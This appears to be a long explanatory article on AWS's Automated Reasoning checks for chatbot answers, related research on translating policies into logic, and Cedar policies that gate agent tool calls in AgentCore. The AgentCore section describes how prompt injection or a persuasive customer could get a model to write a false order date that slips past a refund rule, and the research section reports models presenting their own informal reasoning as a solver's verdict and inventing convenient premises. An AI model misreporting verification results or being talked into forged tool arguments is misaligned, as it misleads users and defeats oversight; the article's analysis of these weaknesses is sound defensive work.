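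This test is strict. Suppose a customer wants to return two $150 items after 45 days, and the chatbot refuses under the refund policy. Two models record the amount as $150, the price of each item, and the third records the total of $300. The refusal is correct either way, because the purchase is too old. But a statement about $150 refunds and one about $300 refunds don't follow from each other, so the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3. Both scores are below the threshold, and the service reports an ambiguity.

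LINC, an earlier system from another group, would instead approve the refusal in this case. It takes several translations from one model, runs the solver on each, and uses the majority result, and all three translations here lead to the same result. An and colleagues compare the translations themselves. This also catches cases where a model reaches the right result by misreading the question, but it leaves some correct answers unapproved.

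The comparison doesn't use the policy's rules, so it treats two variables with the same meaning as unrelated. If one model uses *tenureMonths* and another uses *monthsOfService*, their translations disagree even when both are right. This is one reason to merge duplicate variables beforehand. The comparison also can't detect a misreading that all the models share.

### The seven findings

For each pair, the service returns one of seven findings. The table lists them in An and colleagues' order of precedence. M is the policy model, and "entail" means that whenever the first statement is true, the second must be true too. The examples use the shop's rule that refunds are available only within 30 days and need a manager's approval above $200.

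| Finding | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | The two $150 items |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text with the policy's variables | "We close at six." |
| Impossible | M entails not P | "The shop refunded you after 45 days, so a manager must have approved it." |
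| Invalid | M and P entail not C | "You bought it 45 days ago, so you will get a refund." |
| Valid | M and P entail C | "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can't get a refund." |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither C nor not C | "You bought it for $50 ten days ago, so you will get a refund." |

The answer in the last example is not Valid, even though a $50 refund after ten days breaks no rule, because the shop's rule limits refunds but does not guarantee them. The shop could refuse the refund and still comply. The answer "you will get a refund" cannot receive a Valid finding until somebody adds a rule that guarantees refunds in certain cases, and the shop would have to say whether it meant to guarantee them.

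The service checks for Impossible before Valid because any answer follows logically from contradictory rules or facts. An Impossible finding can mean that the customer gave inconsistent facts, or that two rules, such as the shop's 30-day limit and a 60-day promise, conflict in a way nobody noticed during vetting.

In the preview, an answer that depended on unstated assumptions could count as valid, and the service listed the assumptions next to it, according to AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*. Such an answer is now Satisfiable, so an application that shows customers only Valid answers will withhold it.

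A Valid finding covers only what the models could translate. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the claim may be Valid.

The service also assumes the premises are true. It can verify that seniors get a discount without checking whether the customer is a senior. This matters most when the chatbot supplies the fact. If a customer never mentions a purchase date and the chatbot replies, "You bought it 45 days ago, so you can't get a refund," the models may translate the invented date as a premise, and the answer passes.

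### A park visit on $35.40

The park policy shows how an answer can be wrong even when its calculation looks right. Regular admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, each worth $1 at the gate. Credits come in blocks of five for $3, and anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's final expense.

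A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports that answer. The low-season fee is $37.50, and the 40% discount reduces it to $22.50. The processing fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than the senior has.

With credits, the discount drops to 25%, so the fee is $28.125 plus the $10 processing fee, or $38.125. The visitor can cover up to half of this with credits, which allows 15 but not 20:

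| Credits used | Cost of credits | Rest of the fee, in cash | Total with tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.7375 |
| 10 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.5375 |
| 15 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.3375 |

Fifteen credits bring the total to just under $35.40, so the visitor can get in. This is easy to miss because buying five or ten credits costs more than buying none. An and colleagues gave the policy and the chatbot's answer to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both models output yes. Their responses mentioned that credits reduce the discount but ruled out buying them without calculating the total. Newer models may well do better.

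All three of the service's translations were the same. P was that the visitor is a senior, it is low season and $35.40 is available, and C was that entry is not allowed. The solver found values that satisfy the policy and P but make C false, which ruled out Valid. It also found values that satisfy the policy and P and make C true, which ruled out Invalid, so the finding was Satisfiable.

The feedback includes both sets of values. In the first, the visitor buys three blocks of credits for $9 and has $23.18 left for the gate after setting aside the tax. Together with the 15 credits, that makes $38.18, just above the fee of $38.125. In the second, the visitor buys no credits and can't get in. The published values use *finalAdmissionFee* inconsistently, since it is $38.125 before tax in the first set and $35.75 after tax in the second. This would give a reviewer good reason to examine the rules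 that define the variable.

To a person, "no" is the wrong answer, because the visitor wanted to know whether there is any way to pay. The rules can't express that question because they have no quantifiers, such as "there exists". The solver instead treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about the visitor, so "yes" would also be Satisfiable. An answer that mentions the credits, such as "yes, if you buy 15 credits first", can be Valid because it adds the missing fact to the premises.

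The finding also depends on how the policy model handles tax. An and colleagues apply the 10% to what the visitor actually spends, including the $9 for credits. If the park charged tax on the full $38.125 fee, the total with 15 credits would be $35.94, and no option would cost less than $35.75. The chatbot's "no" would then be Valid. Translating the answer three times wouldn't reveal a misreading of the tax rule, because the policy model already contains one reading of it before anyone asks a question.

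### Using the feedback to rewrite an answer

The service returns its findings but never blocks an answer, leaving the company's own application to act on them. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends showing Valid answers to the customer and sending Invalid or Satisfiable ones back to the chatbot's language model. The new prompt contains the original answer, the premises and conclusion the service extracted, and the rules the answer contradicts. It also includes an instruction to make the answer consistent with the policy or explain what further information the model needs. The service then checks the new version. AWS suggests stopping after two to five rounds and giving the customer a fallback message or a warning.

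For an Invalid answer, the contradicted rule usually shows what to change. In AWS's demonstration of the preview, an airline passenger asks to correct a misspelled name on a ticket at the airport. The chatbot says yes, but the policy allows such changes only by email. The service identifies the rule and reports that the submission method would have to be email for the answer to be valid.

A Satisfiable answer contradicts no rule, so the useful information is the difference between the two sets of values. In the park example, they differ in the credits, so the model could revise its answer to "Yes, if you buy 15 credits for $9. Without credits, you need $35.75."

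Adding a condition doesn't always help the customer. An answer such as "You can get a refund if the shop guarantees one in your case" might pass the check but give the customer no useful information. AWS also suggests having the language model turn the two sets of values into a question, such as how long ago the customer bought the item. The application can do the same when the finding is TranslationAmbiguous, because the feedback then contains two competing translations and a case in which they differ.

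Developers can also leave the check out by accident. In Converse, one of Bedrock's interfaces for calling language models, the check runs only if the developer has marked some of the content for it. Otherwise the request succeeds without an error message, and the only sign that nothing was checked is a usage count of zero. AWS's sample code for combining findings also ranks NoTranslations as less serious than Valid, so it rates an answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim as Valid overall, though AWS tells developers to look at the untranslated parts separately.

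### What changed from access policies

As in Zelkova, the solver proves a claim by searching for a counterexample. Comparing translations is also similar to Zelkova's comparison of two access policies, because both test whether one formula follows from another.

An access policy settles every request, however, because AWS denies whatever the policy doesn't allow. Written policies leave many cases open. A handbook may never mention part-time employees on sabbatical, but that doesn't mean they get nothing. The service therefore needs the Satisfiable finding, which has no counterpart when Zelkova analyzes an individual request.

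The larger change is where the formulas come from. Zelkova starts with a policy and a question that people have already put into formal language. In Automated Reasoning checks, a language model has to interpret a policy written in prose, and other models have to interpret every question and answer. In his conversation with All Things Distributed, Cook put getting autoformalization right first among the field's biggest challenges.

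The same language models also make it easier to show people what a formula means. Cook described to Software Engineering Daily how a program can use a formula's structure to find unusual cases and translate them into plain English. A benefits manager who can't read SMT-LIB can still say whether someone employed for three months should get parental leave. But the manager has to see the right case, and with more than a thousand rules there are far more cases than anyone can review.

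## How reliable the chatbot check is, and where translation into logic fails

An and colleagues tested how often Amazon's service approves a wrong answer or fails to approve a correct one.

### Amazon's main experiment

They started from ConditionalQA, a dataset of questions about long documents, in which many answers are correct only under certain conditions. To get wrong answers, they altered correct ones, mostly by removing a condition or reversing the conclusion. If a shop gives refunds when a manager approves them, "yes, if a manager approves" might become "yes" or "no, if a manager approves".

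The final test has 377 correct answers and 186 that the service shouldn't approve. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so An and colleagues ran all 563 question-answer pairs three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody had corrected the policy models, so the results show how the service performs without human vetting.

They compared the service with language-model judges, which read the document and decide directly whether an answer is right, and with LINC, the earlier system that takes a majority vote over solver results. The table counts each run separately, giving 1,131 correct answers and 558 wrong ones. Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that a check approves. The soundness rate is the share of all 1,689 decisions that are not approvals of wrong answers.

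| Check | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's service, all three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, two of three must agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three judges, all must approve | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
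| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

Only LINC and the two versions of the service that compare translations reached Amazon's 99% target for the soundness rate. LINC made one wrong approval, but it failed to turn the text into usable logic in 696 of the 1,689 runs, compared with 5 for the service in its strictest setting.

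Comparing three translations instead of relying on one prevented 17 wrong approvals, but it also prevented 148 correct ones, almost nine for each wrong one.

The judges might do better with different instructions. Their prompt is mostly the service's user guide, including advice on confidence thresholds that a judge doesn't need. In a separate run, An and colleagues gave the three judges the extracted rules instead of the document. The soundness rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, while recall fell from 29% to 24.7%. Writing a policy as explicit rules therefore seems to make a check more cautious, even without a solver.

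### How to read the soundness rate

A check that approves nothing has a soundness rate of 100%, since it never approves a wrong answer. Approving every answer in this test would score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

The soundness rate was chosen as the measure because it shows how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. Customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day had said in their feedback that they want to know this.

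In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about one in 18. The share would be lower for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes. If 95% of a chatbot's answers were correct, and the check approved correct and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, about one approved answer in 160 would be wrong. To calculate this share for its own chatbot, a company needs to know the chatbot's error rate and the check's recall, as well as its soundness rate.

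Much of the service's lead over the judges comes from approving less often. Randomly discarding 54% of the three judges' approvals would leave about 169 correct and 14 wrong ones. The judges would then match the service's recall and have a soundness rate of 99.2%, which meets Amazon's target. The service did slightly better, with 10 wrong approvals, but a gap of four is weak evidence of a real difference, especially since every question appears three times.

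The service is still very good at stopping wrong answers. It let through only 10 of the 558, while SelfCheckGPT, a method that looks for inconsistencies among several sampled responses, let through 118. SelfCheckGPT approved 86.3% of the correct answers, and its precision of 89.2% was only about five points lower than the service's.

An and colleagues defend the low recall by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a missed one. Telling customers they qualify for a 0% loan when they don't can cause damage, whereas an application can rewrite an unapproved answer or pass the question to staff. This approach works if the staff can keep up. In the test, the service left 1,510 of the 1,689 answers unapproved, including 962 that were correct.

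### The advertised 99%

AWS advertises a similar-sounding figure. Its launch post promised up to 99% "verification accuracy", and *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) described this as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". In the February 2026 conversation with Cook in All Things Distributed, the wording is that the service "can verify accuracy by up to 99%". AWS repeated the claim in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. AWS gave no formula and named no test set in any of these sources.

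AWS's phrase "accuracy at detecting correct responses" sounds like recall, which was 14.9% in the main experiment. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that are right, was 42.4%. AWS probably means the soundness rate, since it is the only one of An and colleagues' headline results that fits the claim. If so, the advertisement is misleading, because a customer could reasonably expect the service to recognize nearly all correct answers.

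AWS also places the 99% figure next to phrases such as "provable assurance". The solver proves that a conclusion follows from the rules and premises it receives, but the 99% measures the whole process, including the language models' translations, which nobody has proved correct.

### Vetting an airline's refund policy

Human vetting can improve these numbers. An and colleagues compared two policy models of Ryanair's refund policy, one as the service produced it and one that people had spent several person-hours correcting. Their 62 tests were sentences from the policy and question-answer pairs written by a language model and three people.

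Without vetting, the service approved 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 wrong ones, for a soundness rate of 96.8% and a recall of 25%. With vetting, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones, raising soundness to 100% and recall to 45.5%. The gain in recall is encouraging, but 18 wrong answers are too few to give much confidence in the 100% soundness rate. A check that approves one wrong answer in ten would still approve none of the 18 about 15% of the time. Also, only about a third of the tests were new to the people who had corrected the model.

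The vetting exposed a conflict that is easy to create when translating a policy. The document begins by denying refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Later, it lists special circumstances in which such passengers may get one. The service extracted these two rules:

(flight operated and passenger did not travel) → not eligible for a refund

passenger was denied boarding → eligible for a refund

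If the airline turns a passenger away from a flight that then departs, the passenger meets both conditions, so the rules make them both eligible and ineligible for a refund. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger that they could get a refund, the service returned Impossible. A human reader understands that the later passage limits the earlier one, but the extracted rule has no exceptions, so somebody has to add them by hand. The service translates a document in separate spans, which probably makes this kind of mistake more likely.

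Other problems were in the policy itself. Under it, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but it isn't clear whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. The airline has to decide what it meant before anyone can write the correct rule.

### Rewriting unapproved answers

An and colleagues also tested whether the service's feedback helps a language model repair its answers. They used vetted policies from six businesses, had a model rewrite each answer the service had not approved, and resubmitted it. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

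Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the feedback shows which missing fact would determine whether the answer is valid. Within five rounds, the model turned 68.8% of these into Valid answers, along with 83.3% of the Invalid ones. It did so for only 24.6% of answers with ambiguous translations and none of the Impossible ones. An and colleagues found that correcting the policy model, for instance by adding a missing variable, was more effective for ambiguous or untranslatable answers.

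The service itself decided which rewritten answers were Valid, so the 46% doesn't show how many were correct. Each new attempt also gives the service another chance to approve a wrong answer. On the ConditionalQA test, with unvetted policy models, the share of Valid answers rose only from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. An and colleagues then gave the final answers to the three judges, and their figures imply that the judges rejected about two in five of the answers the service had approved. This is weak evidence that those answers were wrong, because the judges had also rejected two thirds of the correct answers in the main experiment.

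The 14 questions that the documents don't answer provide a clearer test. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the service approved an answer to one of them. When An and colleagues had the three judges give the feedback and approve the answers instead, the judges approved answers to nine. Three other methods approved answers to all 14.

A check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average because it requires several calls to language models. Three rounds of rewriting can require up to four checks, so a customer might wait a minute, plus the time the chatbot needs to write. The chatbot can't display its answer word by word in the meantime because AWS requires the complete text before a check can begin.

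All of these measurements come from Amazon, and no independent test of the service seems to have been published. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because Amazon hasn't released its altered version of ConditionalQA. An and colleagues note that their artificial errors may not resemble chatbots' real mistakes. A model that overlooks a footnote may make a much subtler error than a reversed "yes". The researchers also warn that numerical tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions can be hard to translate without human help.

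### What translation adds and leaves out

If the solver works properly, a wrong approval usually comes from an error in translating the policy or the answer into logic. Research on other systems gives a better idea of how these errors happen.

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied the task of deciding whether a clause in a real non-disclosure agreement implies a claim, contradicts it, or does neither, which they called Neutral. They took 400 examples from an existing dataset, which people had labelled by ordinary legal interpretation, and relabelled them by strict logic. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to Neutral.

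One contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. In strict logic, this doesn't follow, because nothing in the clause establishes that the agreement states the purpose. Gaps like this probably account for some of the correct answers that Amazon's service didn't approve. Even the two annotators agreed on only 81% of labels when working from the same definitions.

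Wang and colleagues then tested five language models in two ways, either asking the model directly or having it translate the text into logic for a solver. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48% of the time. The last two columns show "unsupported claims accepted", the share of all examples that were Neutral but that the method labelled as implied.

| Model | Accuracy, asked directly | Accuracy, with solver | Unsupported claims accepted, asked directly | Unsupported claims accepted, with solver |
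| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

With every model, the solver at least halved the number of unsupported claims accepted. Amazon's service is similarly cautious. But overall accuracy improved only for Claude, partly because the other models often wrote code the solver couldn't use. After three rounds of repairs, 28.7% of Llama's translations and 23.6% of DeepSeek's were still unusable, compared with none of Claude's.

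Usable code can still misrepresent the text. In one example, the premise is a contract term requiring either party to return all materials on request, and the claim is that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The model's translation adds permissions, obligations and a clause about what survives the end of the agreement, none of which appears in the premise. A solver treats such additions as facts, so it can produce a valid proof from an invented clause.

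Wang and colleagues also asked each model to run the solver itself and report the verdict. In 15.3% to 52.5% of results, depending on the model, the model reported a definite verdict although running its code gave Neutral. The models had apparently reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's. Amazon's service avoids this problem because ordinary software runs the solver and returns the finding. However, a model can also misreport a correct verdict when it explains the result to a user. Huang and Deng (2026) argue in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a proof covers the verdict but not the sentence the user reads, so the software should report the verdict directly.

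### Whether agreement is a good sign

Amazon's main defence against mistranslated answers is to compare several translations. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026), a paper partly from AWS, Hou, Erata and colleagues used agreement between translations to train a smaller, faster translator. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 translate each training text ten times and grouped the translations that a solver found equivalent. If one group dominated, they used a translation from it. If two groups competed, they had a language model choose between them. If the translations were widely scattered, the researchers combined the two leading candidates or dropped the text.

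The resulting model has 7 billion parameters. On logic problems written in English, its first translation into logic was equivalent to the reference translation 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before training. With ten attempts, at least one was equivalent in only 55.2% of cases.

In a separate analysis of this model, a translation from the largest group of agreeing translations was correct 25.9% of the time, only slightly more often than one chosen at random (24.1%). Amazon's stricter test, which requires different models to agree, may well do better, but it can't catch an error they all share.

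Hou and colleagues' prompt shows how such an error could arise. It contains a worked example about someone named Rina, for whom exactly one of two statements holds: she is a student, or she doesn't know that caffeine counts as a drug. The example's formula has a stray "not", so it is true only if both statements hold or neither does. Several models that learned from the example could make the same error and so agree perfectly.

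### Rules that need calculation and rules that need judgment

Some policies are far better suited to translation than others. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four policies into logic programs. For each question, another language model extracted the facts, such as the weight of a bag, and a solver worked out the answer. These programs can express rules that hold unless an exception applies, which would have suited Ryanair's refund policy. The table shows results for four models of different sizes.

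| Policy | Best result from a model alone | Results with a logic program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 61% to 100% |
| Income tax | 10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 39% | 36% to 50% |
| Workplace conduct | 96% | 93% to 97% |

The airline result is impressive, but the models working alone averaged only about 65 tokens per response and might have done better by calculating step by step. The logic programs also made the results more stable. When Nair and colleagues reworded the questions or added distracting details, accuracy with a program fell by at most 7 percentage points.

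All four models scored 31% on income tax despite differing in size, so the problem was probably the program they shared. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations don't cover the whole policy. A missing rule affects every question that depends on it, even if the model extracts the facts correctly.

The airline policy was ambiguous too. For 94 of the 300 questions, the solver found two or three permissible answers, because the policy doesn't say which of several bags travels free. Nair and colleagues told it to choose the cheapest option. That seems a sensible reading of the policy, but the airline might disagree.

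Using logic made almost no difference on workplace conduct. The rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The hard part is deciding whether a described situation breaks a rule, and the language model has to do that with or without logic.

Oh, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, designed a system called Logitext for such rules. It leaves vague clauses in plain English and translates only the connections between them. Their main example is a content policy that, in simplified form, becomes:

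disruptive = aimed at a group and the group shares a protected trait and (biased or violent or genocidal)

A language model decides whether each clause is true of a message, and the solver combines the results. The system can also produce test messages. The solver picks a combination of true and false clauses that fits the policy, and a language model writes a message to match. The model then checks the message against each clause and revises it if necessary. If it can't find a suitable message, the solver tries another combination. Using a solver helps because language models are bad at listing combinations. GPT-5 missed more than 99% of those that a solver could find.

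In classification tests with 100 examples for each of five legal tasks, Logitext beat a directly prompted model on four, by 1 to 11 percentage points. On the fifth, about whether companies disclose certifications in their supply chains, Logitext scored 33% and the directly prompted model scored 72%. Oh and colleagues traced failures mainly to the model misjudging individual clauses. Sometimes the same model was right when it judged the text as a whole. In other cases, whoever had marked up the document had treated a list of examples as a list of requirements.

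The formula can still give the right result when the model misjudges a clause. If the clauses are joined by "or" and a message is violent, wrongly calling it biased as well doesn't change the result. But if they are joined by "and", one wrong "false" is enough to reverse a correct classification.

Amazon's service can handle vague terms similarly, with a true-or-false variable such as "the doctor's note is genuine", but a language model then has to judge from the conversation whether the variable is true.

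### Checking each step of an argument

The checks described so far apply to answers, but language models also write out chains of reasoning, which can contain mistakes even when the answer is right. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026), another paper partly from AWS, describes a system that checks these chains one step at a time.

In their example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. VeriCoT translates each step of the model's reasoning and asks a solver whether it follows from what is already established:

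1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob" comes straight from the question.
2. "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow yet, so a language model looks for a missing premise. It proposes that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and marks this as common sense.
3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies" follows from the rule in the document, which sets a higher age limit.
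4. "Charlie qualifies" follows from the earlier steps.

A step fails if it contradicts earlier steps, if the system can't translate it, or if no suitable premise supports it. A contradiction is easy to confuse with a lack of support. Feng and colleagues write that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict the premise that Charlie is at most 18, but both can be true. The solver would find the step unsupported, and would need a second premise about Charlie's minimum age to find a contradiction.

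Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. For the puzzles, 45.2% of the reasoning passed the check, and the final answer was correct in 94.1% of those cases, compared with 75.8% overall. For the biomedical questions, 25.3% passed, and accuracy was 84.3% compared with 81.4% overall. For tax law, 15.2% passed, and accuracy was 87% compared with 80% overall. The biomedical gain is small for a check that three quarters of the reasoning fails. The accuracy figures measure whether the final answer was right, so they are only indirect evidence that the steps were valid.

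Showing the model its errors and asking it to try again raised the pass rates to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. But for puzzles and tax law, the answers that passed after this step were slightly less likely to be correct than those that had passed before it. Some of the rewritten reasoning had evidently become easier to verify but still didn't lead to the right answer.

VeriCoT's weak point is that a language model supplies the missing premises. The model looks for something that would make the step follow, so it may invent a convenient fact. Feng and colleagues had another language model review the premises, and it found 83.9% of the common-sense ones in tax law acceptable. They say VeriCoT can prove only that the translated steps follow from the translated premises. VeriCoT also generates new premises for each argument, so a company can't vet them once and reuse them for every customer, as it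 can with a policy model. Readers can at least see the premises in plain English and reject the ones they don't believe.

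## Policy in AgentCore: deciding which tool calls an agent may make

A tool call needs much less translation than a chatbot's answer. An agent's request to refund $150 already has a name and typed fields, much like a request to read a file in S3, so a solver can reason about it without a language model interpreting it first. AWS relies on this in Policy, the part of AgentCore (Amazon's set of services for running agents) that decides whether each tool call may go ahead. AWS announced a preview in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and the full release in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

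AWS's May 2026 post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the language model as untrusted and checking its tool calls at a gateway. This is because the model may invent a harmful action, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a customer's message or a tool's output (prompt injection).

Policy in AgentCore uses the vocabulary of access policies almost unchanged. The tool is the action, the gateway is the resource, and the arguments of the call are part of the context. The principal is whoever the access token identifies, which in AWS's examples is the customer the agent is serving.

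### How Cedar decides

AgentCore's policies are in Cedar, the language whose analysis caught the mistake about interns in the to-do-list application. Each policy starts with "permit" or "forbid" and specifies a principal, an action and a resource, followed by optional conditions. AWS gives an online shop two policies for refunds, which in shortened form are:

permit ProcessRefund when refundAmount < 500

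forbid ProcessRefund when orderDate + 90 days < now

Cedar combines policies the way AWS combines access statements. It denies a request unless a policy permits it, and a forbid overrides any permit. A $600 refund fails because no permit covers it, and a $100 refund on a 120-day-old order fails because the forbid overrides the permit. Cedar policies have no loops, can't change data and keep no state between requests, so their order doesn't matter and the same request with the same data always gets the same decision.

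*How We Built Cedar* explains that if a policy runs into an error, for example by reading a field that the request lacks, Cedar ignores that policy and decides without it. This is safe for a permit policy, since ignoring it can only lead to a denial, but ignoring a forbid policy could allow a request that the policy should block.

Cedar's validator reduces this risk. It checks each policy against a schema that lists each action's fields and their types. It rejects policies that misspell a field, compare a number with a word, or read an optional field without checking that it is there. This rules out most errors.

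Cutler and colleagues measured a median decision time of 4 to 5 microseconds in an application modelled on Google Drive, with 99% of decisions taking less than 10 microseconds. These times exclude fetching the data, but the added delay is unlikely to matter when an agent already waits seconds for a language model.

### What AWS has proved about Cedar

Cutler and colleagues built a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that Cedar denies any request that matches a forbid policy and never allows a request without a matching permit policy. They also proved that validated policies don't hit the errors the validator is supposed to exclude, and that Cedar can safely skip policies it classes as irrelevant to a request. They found several bugs in the design while working on the proofs.

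A separate program, written in the ordinary programming language Rust, makes the actual decisions. To check that it matches the Lean model, AWS runs both on large numbers of random policies and requests and compares the results. By 2024, this had exposed nearly two dozen bugs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) argues that such testing changes what must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. It proposes generating the enforcement code from the specification, so that a proof covers the link between them, but the policy language in this approach can express less than Cedar.

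Cedar also has a symbolic compiler, which translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver. Most types have a direct counterpart in the solver. Text becomes strings, and whole numbers become 64-bit values with the same limited range as in the software. An optional field gets an extra value, "none", for requests that omit it. An expression that causes an error evaluates to "none" too. The compiler represents group membership as an unknown function, with the constraints described earlier to rule out circular groups.

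The Lean proofs that this translation is sound and complete were still in progress in 2024 and were finished a year later, according to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*. AWS released the compiler at the same time, along with Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool for checking policies. AWS says the proofs ensure that the analysis results exactly match how policies behave in production. That claim is slightly too strong, because the match between the Lean model and the Rust program that runs in production has only been tested, not proved.

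The published timings come from small applications. Cutler and colleagues checked whether a rewritten set of policies was equivalent to the original, which took a median of 45 milliseconds for the Google Drive example, 61 for one modelled on GitHub and 120 for the to-do list. The solver took slightly more than half of that time, and the translation took the rest. A large company's policies would presumably take longer, but this kind of analysis runs when somebody changes a policy, so it doesn't slow down the agent.

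### A refund request at the gateway

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to refund $150 for an order placed 45 days ago. With AWS's two refund policies in place, the request goes through these steps:

1. The customer signs in, and the sign-in service issues a token with facts about the customer, such as "tier: Gold". The service signs the token cryptographically, so nobody can alter it without detection.
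2. The language model reads the conversation and writes a call to ProcessRefund, with a refund amount of 150 and the order date as arguments.
3. The gateway intercepts the call. It takes the principal from the token, the action from the tool's name, and the context from the arguments and its own clock.
4. Cedar finds that the permit matches, because 150 is less than 500, and that the forbid doesn't, because 45 days is less than 90. The gateway passes the call to the refund tool.

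The shop can trust some facts in this request more than others. AWS points out that the model can't invent or manipulate the customer's tier, because the tier comes from the signed token. But the model writes the arguments, so they may be wrong. AWS responds that the policies limit the arguments to acceptable values.

This works well for the refund amount. The tool pays the amount in the call, so if the model writes $150, the customer gets $150. A customer can talk the model into a larger refund, but the gateway will still refuse anything of $500 or more.

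The order date is different, because it describes something that has already happened. AWS writes that the second policy denies any refund more than 90 days after the order date, but the order date is one of the arguments the model writes. If a customer convinces the model that a 120-day-old order arrived last week, the model may write last week's date. The forbid policy then doesn't match, and the refund goes through unless the tool looks up the date itself. AWS's bulk discount example has a similar weakness, because it excludes limited-edition products by checking a list of product types that the model writes.

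The *approved* field in the shop's original refund rule would be useless if it were an argument to the tool call, because the model could set it to "true". A rule that depends on a fact about the world must get that fact from a source the model doesn't control, such as the token.

### Hiding tools the agent could never use

The gateway also limits which tools it shows the agent. Agents usually begin by requesting a list of available tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface. The gateway can't fully evaluate the policies at that point because the agent hasn't yet written any arguments for a tool call.

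Cedar can still evaluate them in part, by filling in the known values and simplifying what remains. AWS's discount policy permits ApplyBulkDiscount if the customer's tier is Platinum, the order has at least 50 items, and none of them is a limited edition or a seasonal special. For a Silver customer, the first condition is false, so no arguments could make the policy permit the call. If no other policy permits the discount, the gateway leaves the tool off the list. For a Platinum customer, the decision still depends on the order, so the tool stays on the list.

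AWS says this eliminates a class of risk, because a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been told about. A model might still guess the name of a hidden tool, perhaps because a customer mentions it, but the gateway would deny the call. The main benefit is probably that the agent doesn't promise customers a discount they can't have or waste time on calls that are bound to fail.

### Three mistakes a solver can find

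The policies themselves may contain mistakes, and AWS works through three that Cedar Analysis can catch.

**A permit that never applies.** Somebody wants Gold and Platinum customers to get refunds of up to $1,000 but writes "and" where they need "or". The condition becomes:

tier = Gold and tier = Platinum and refundAmount ≤ 1000

A customer has only one tier, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the policy permits nothing. This mistake is safe, but customers who should get a refund don't get one.

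Fixing it requires changing the "and" to "or" and putting brackets around the two tier comparisons, because AWS's full policy first checks that the token contains a tier. Without brackets, Cedar would read the new condition as "(the token has a tier, and it is Gold) or the tier is Platinum", and the second half would look up the tier even when the token has none. The validator should reject that version.

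The opposite mistake is a permit that always applies. AWS gives the example of a discount for orders of "at least 100 or fewer than 100" items, which covers every order. The solver detects this mistake by searching for an order that the condition excludes and finding none.

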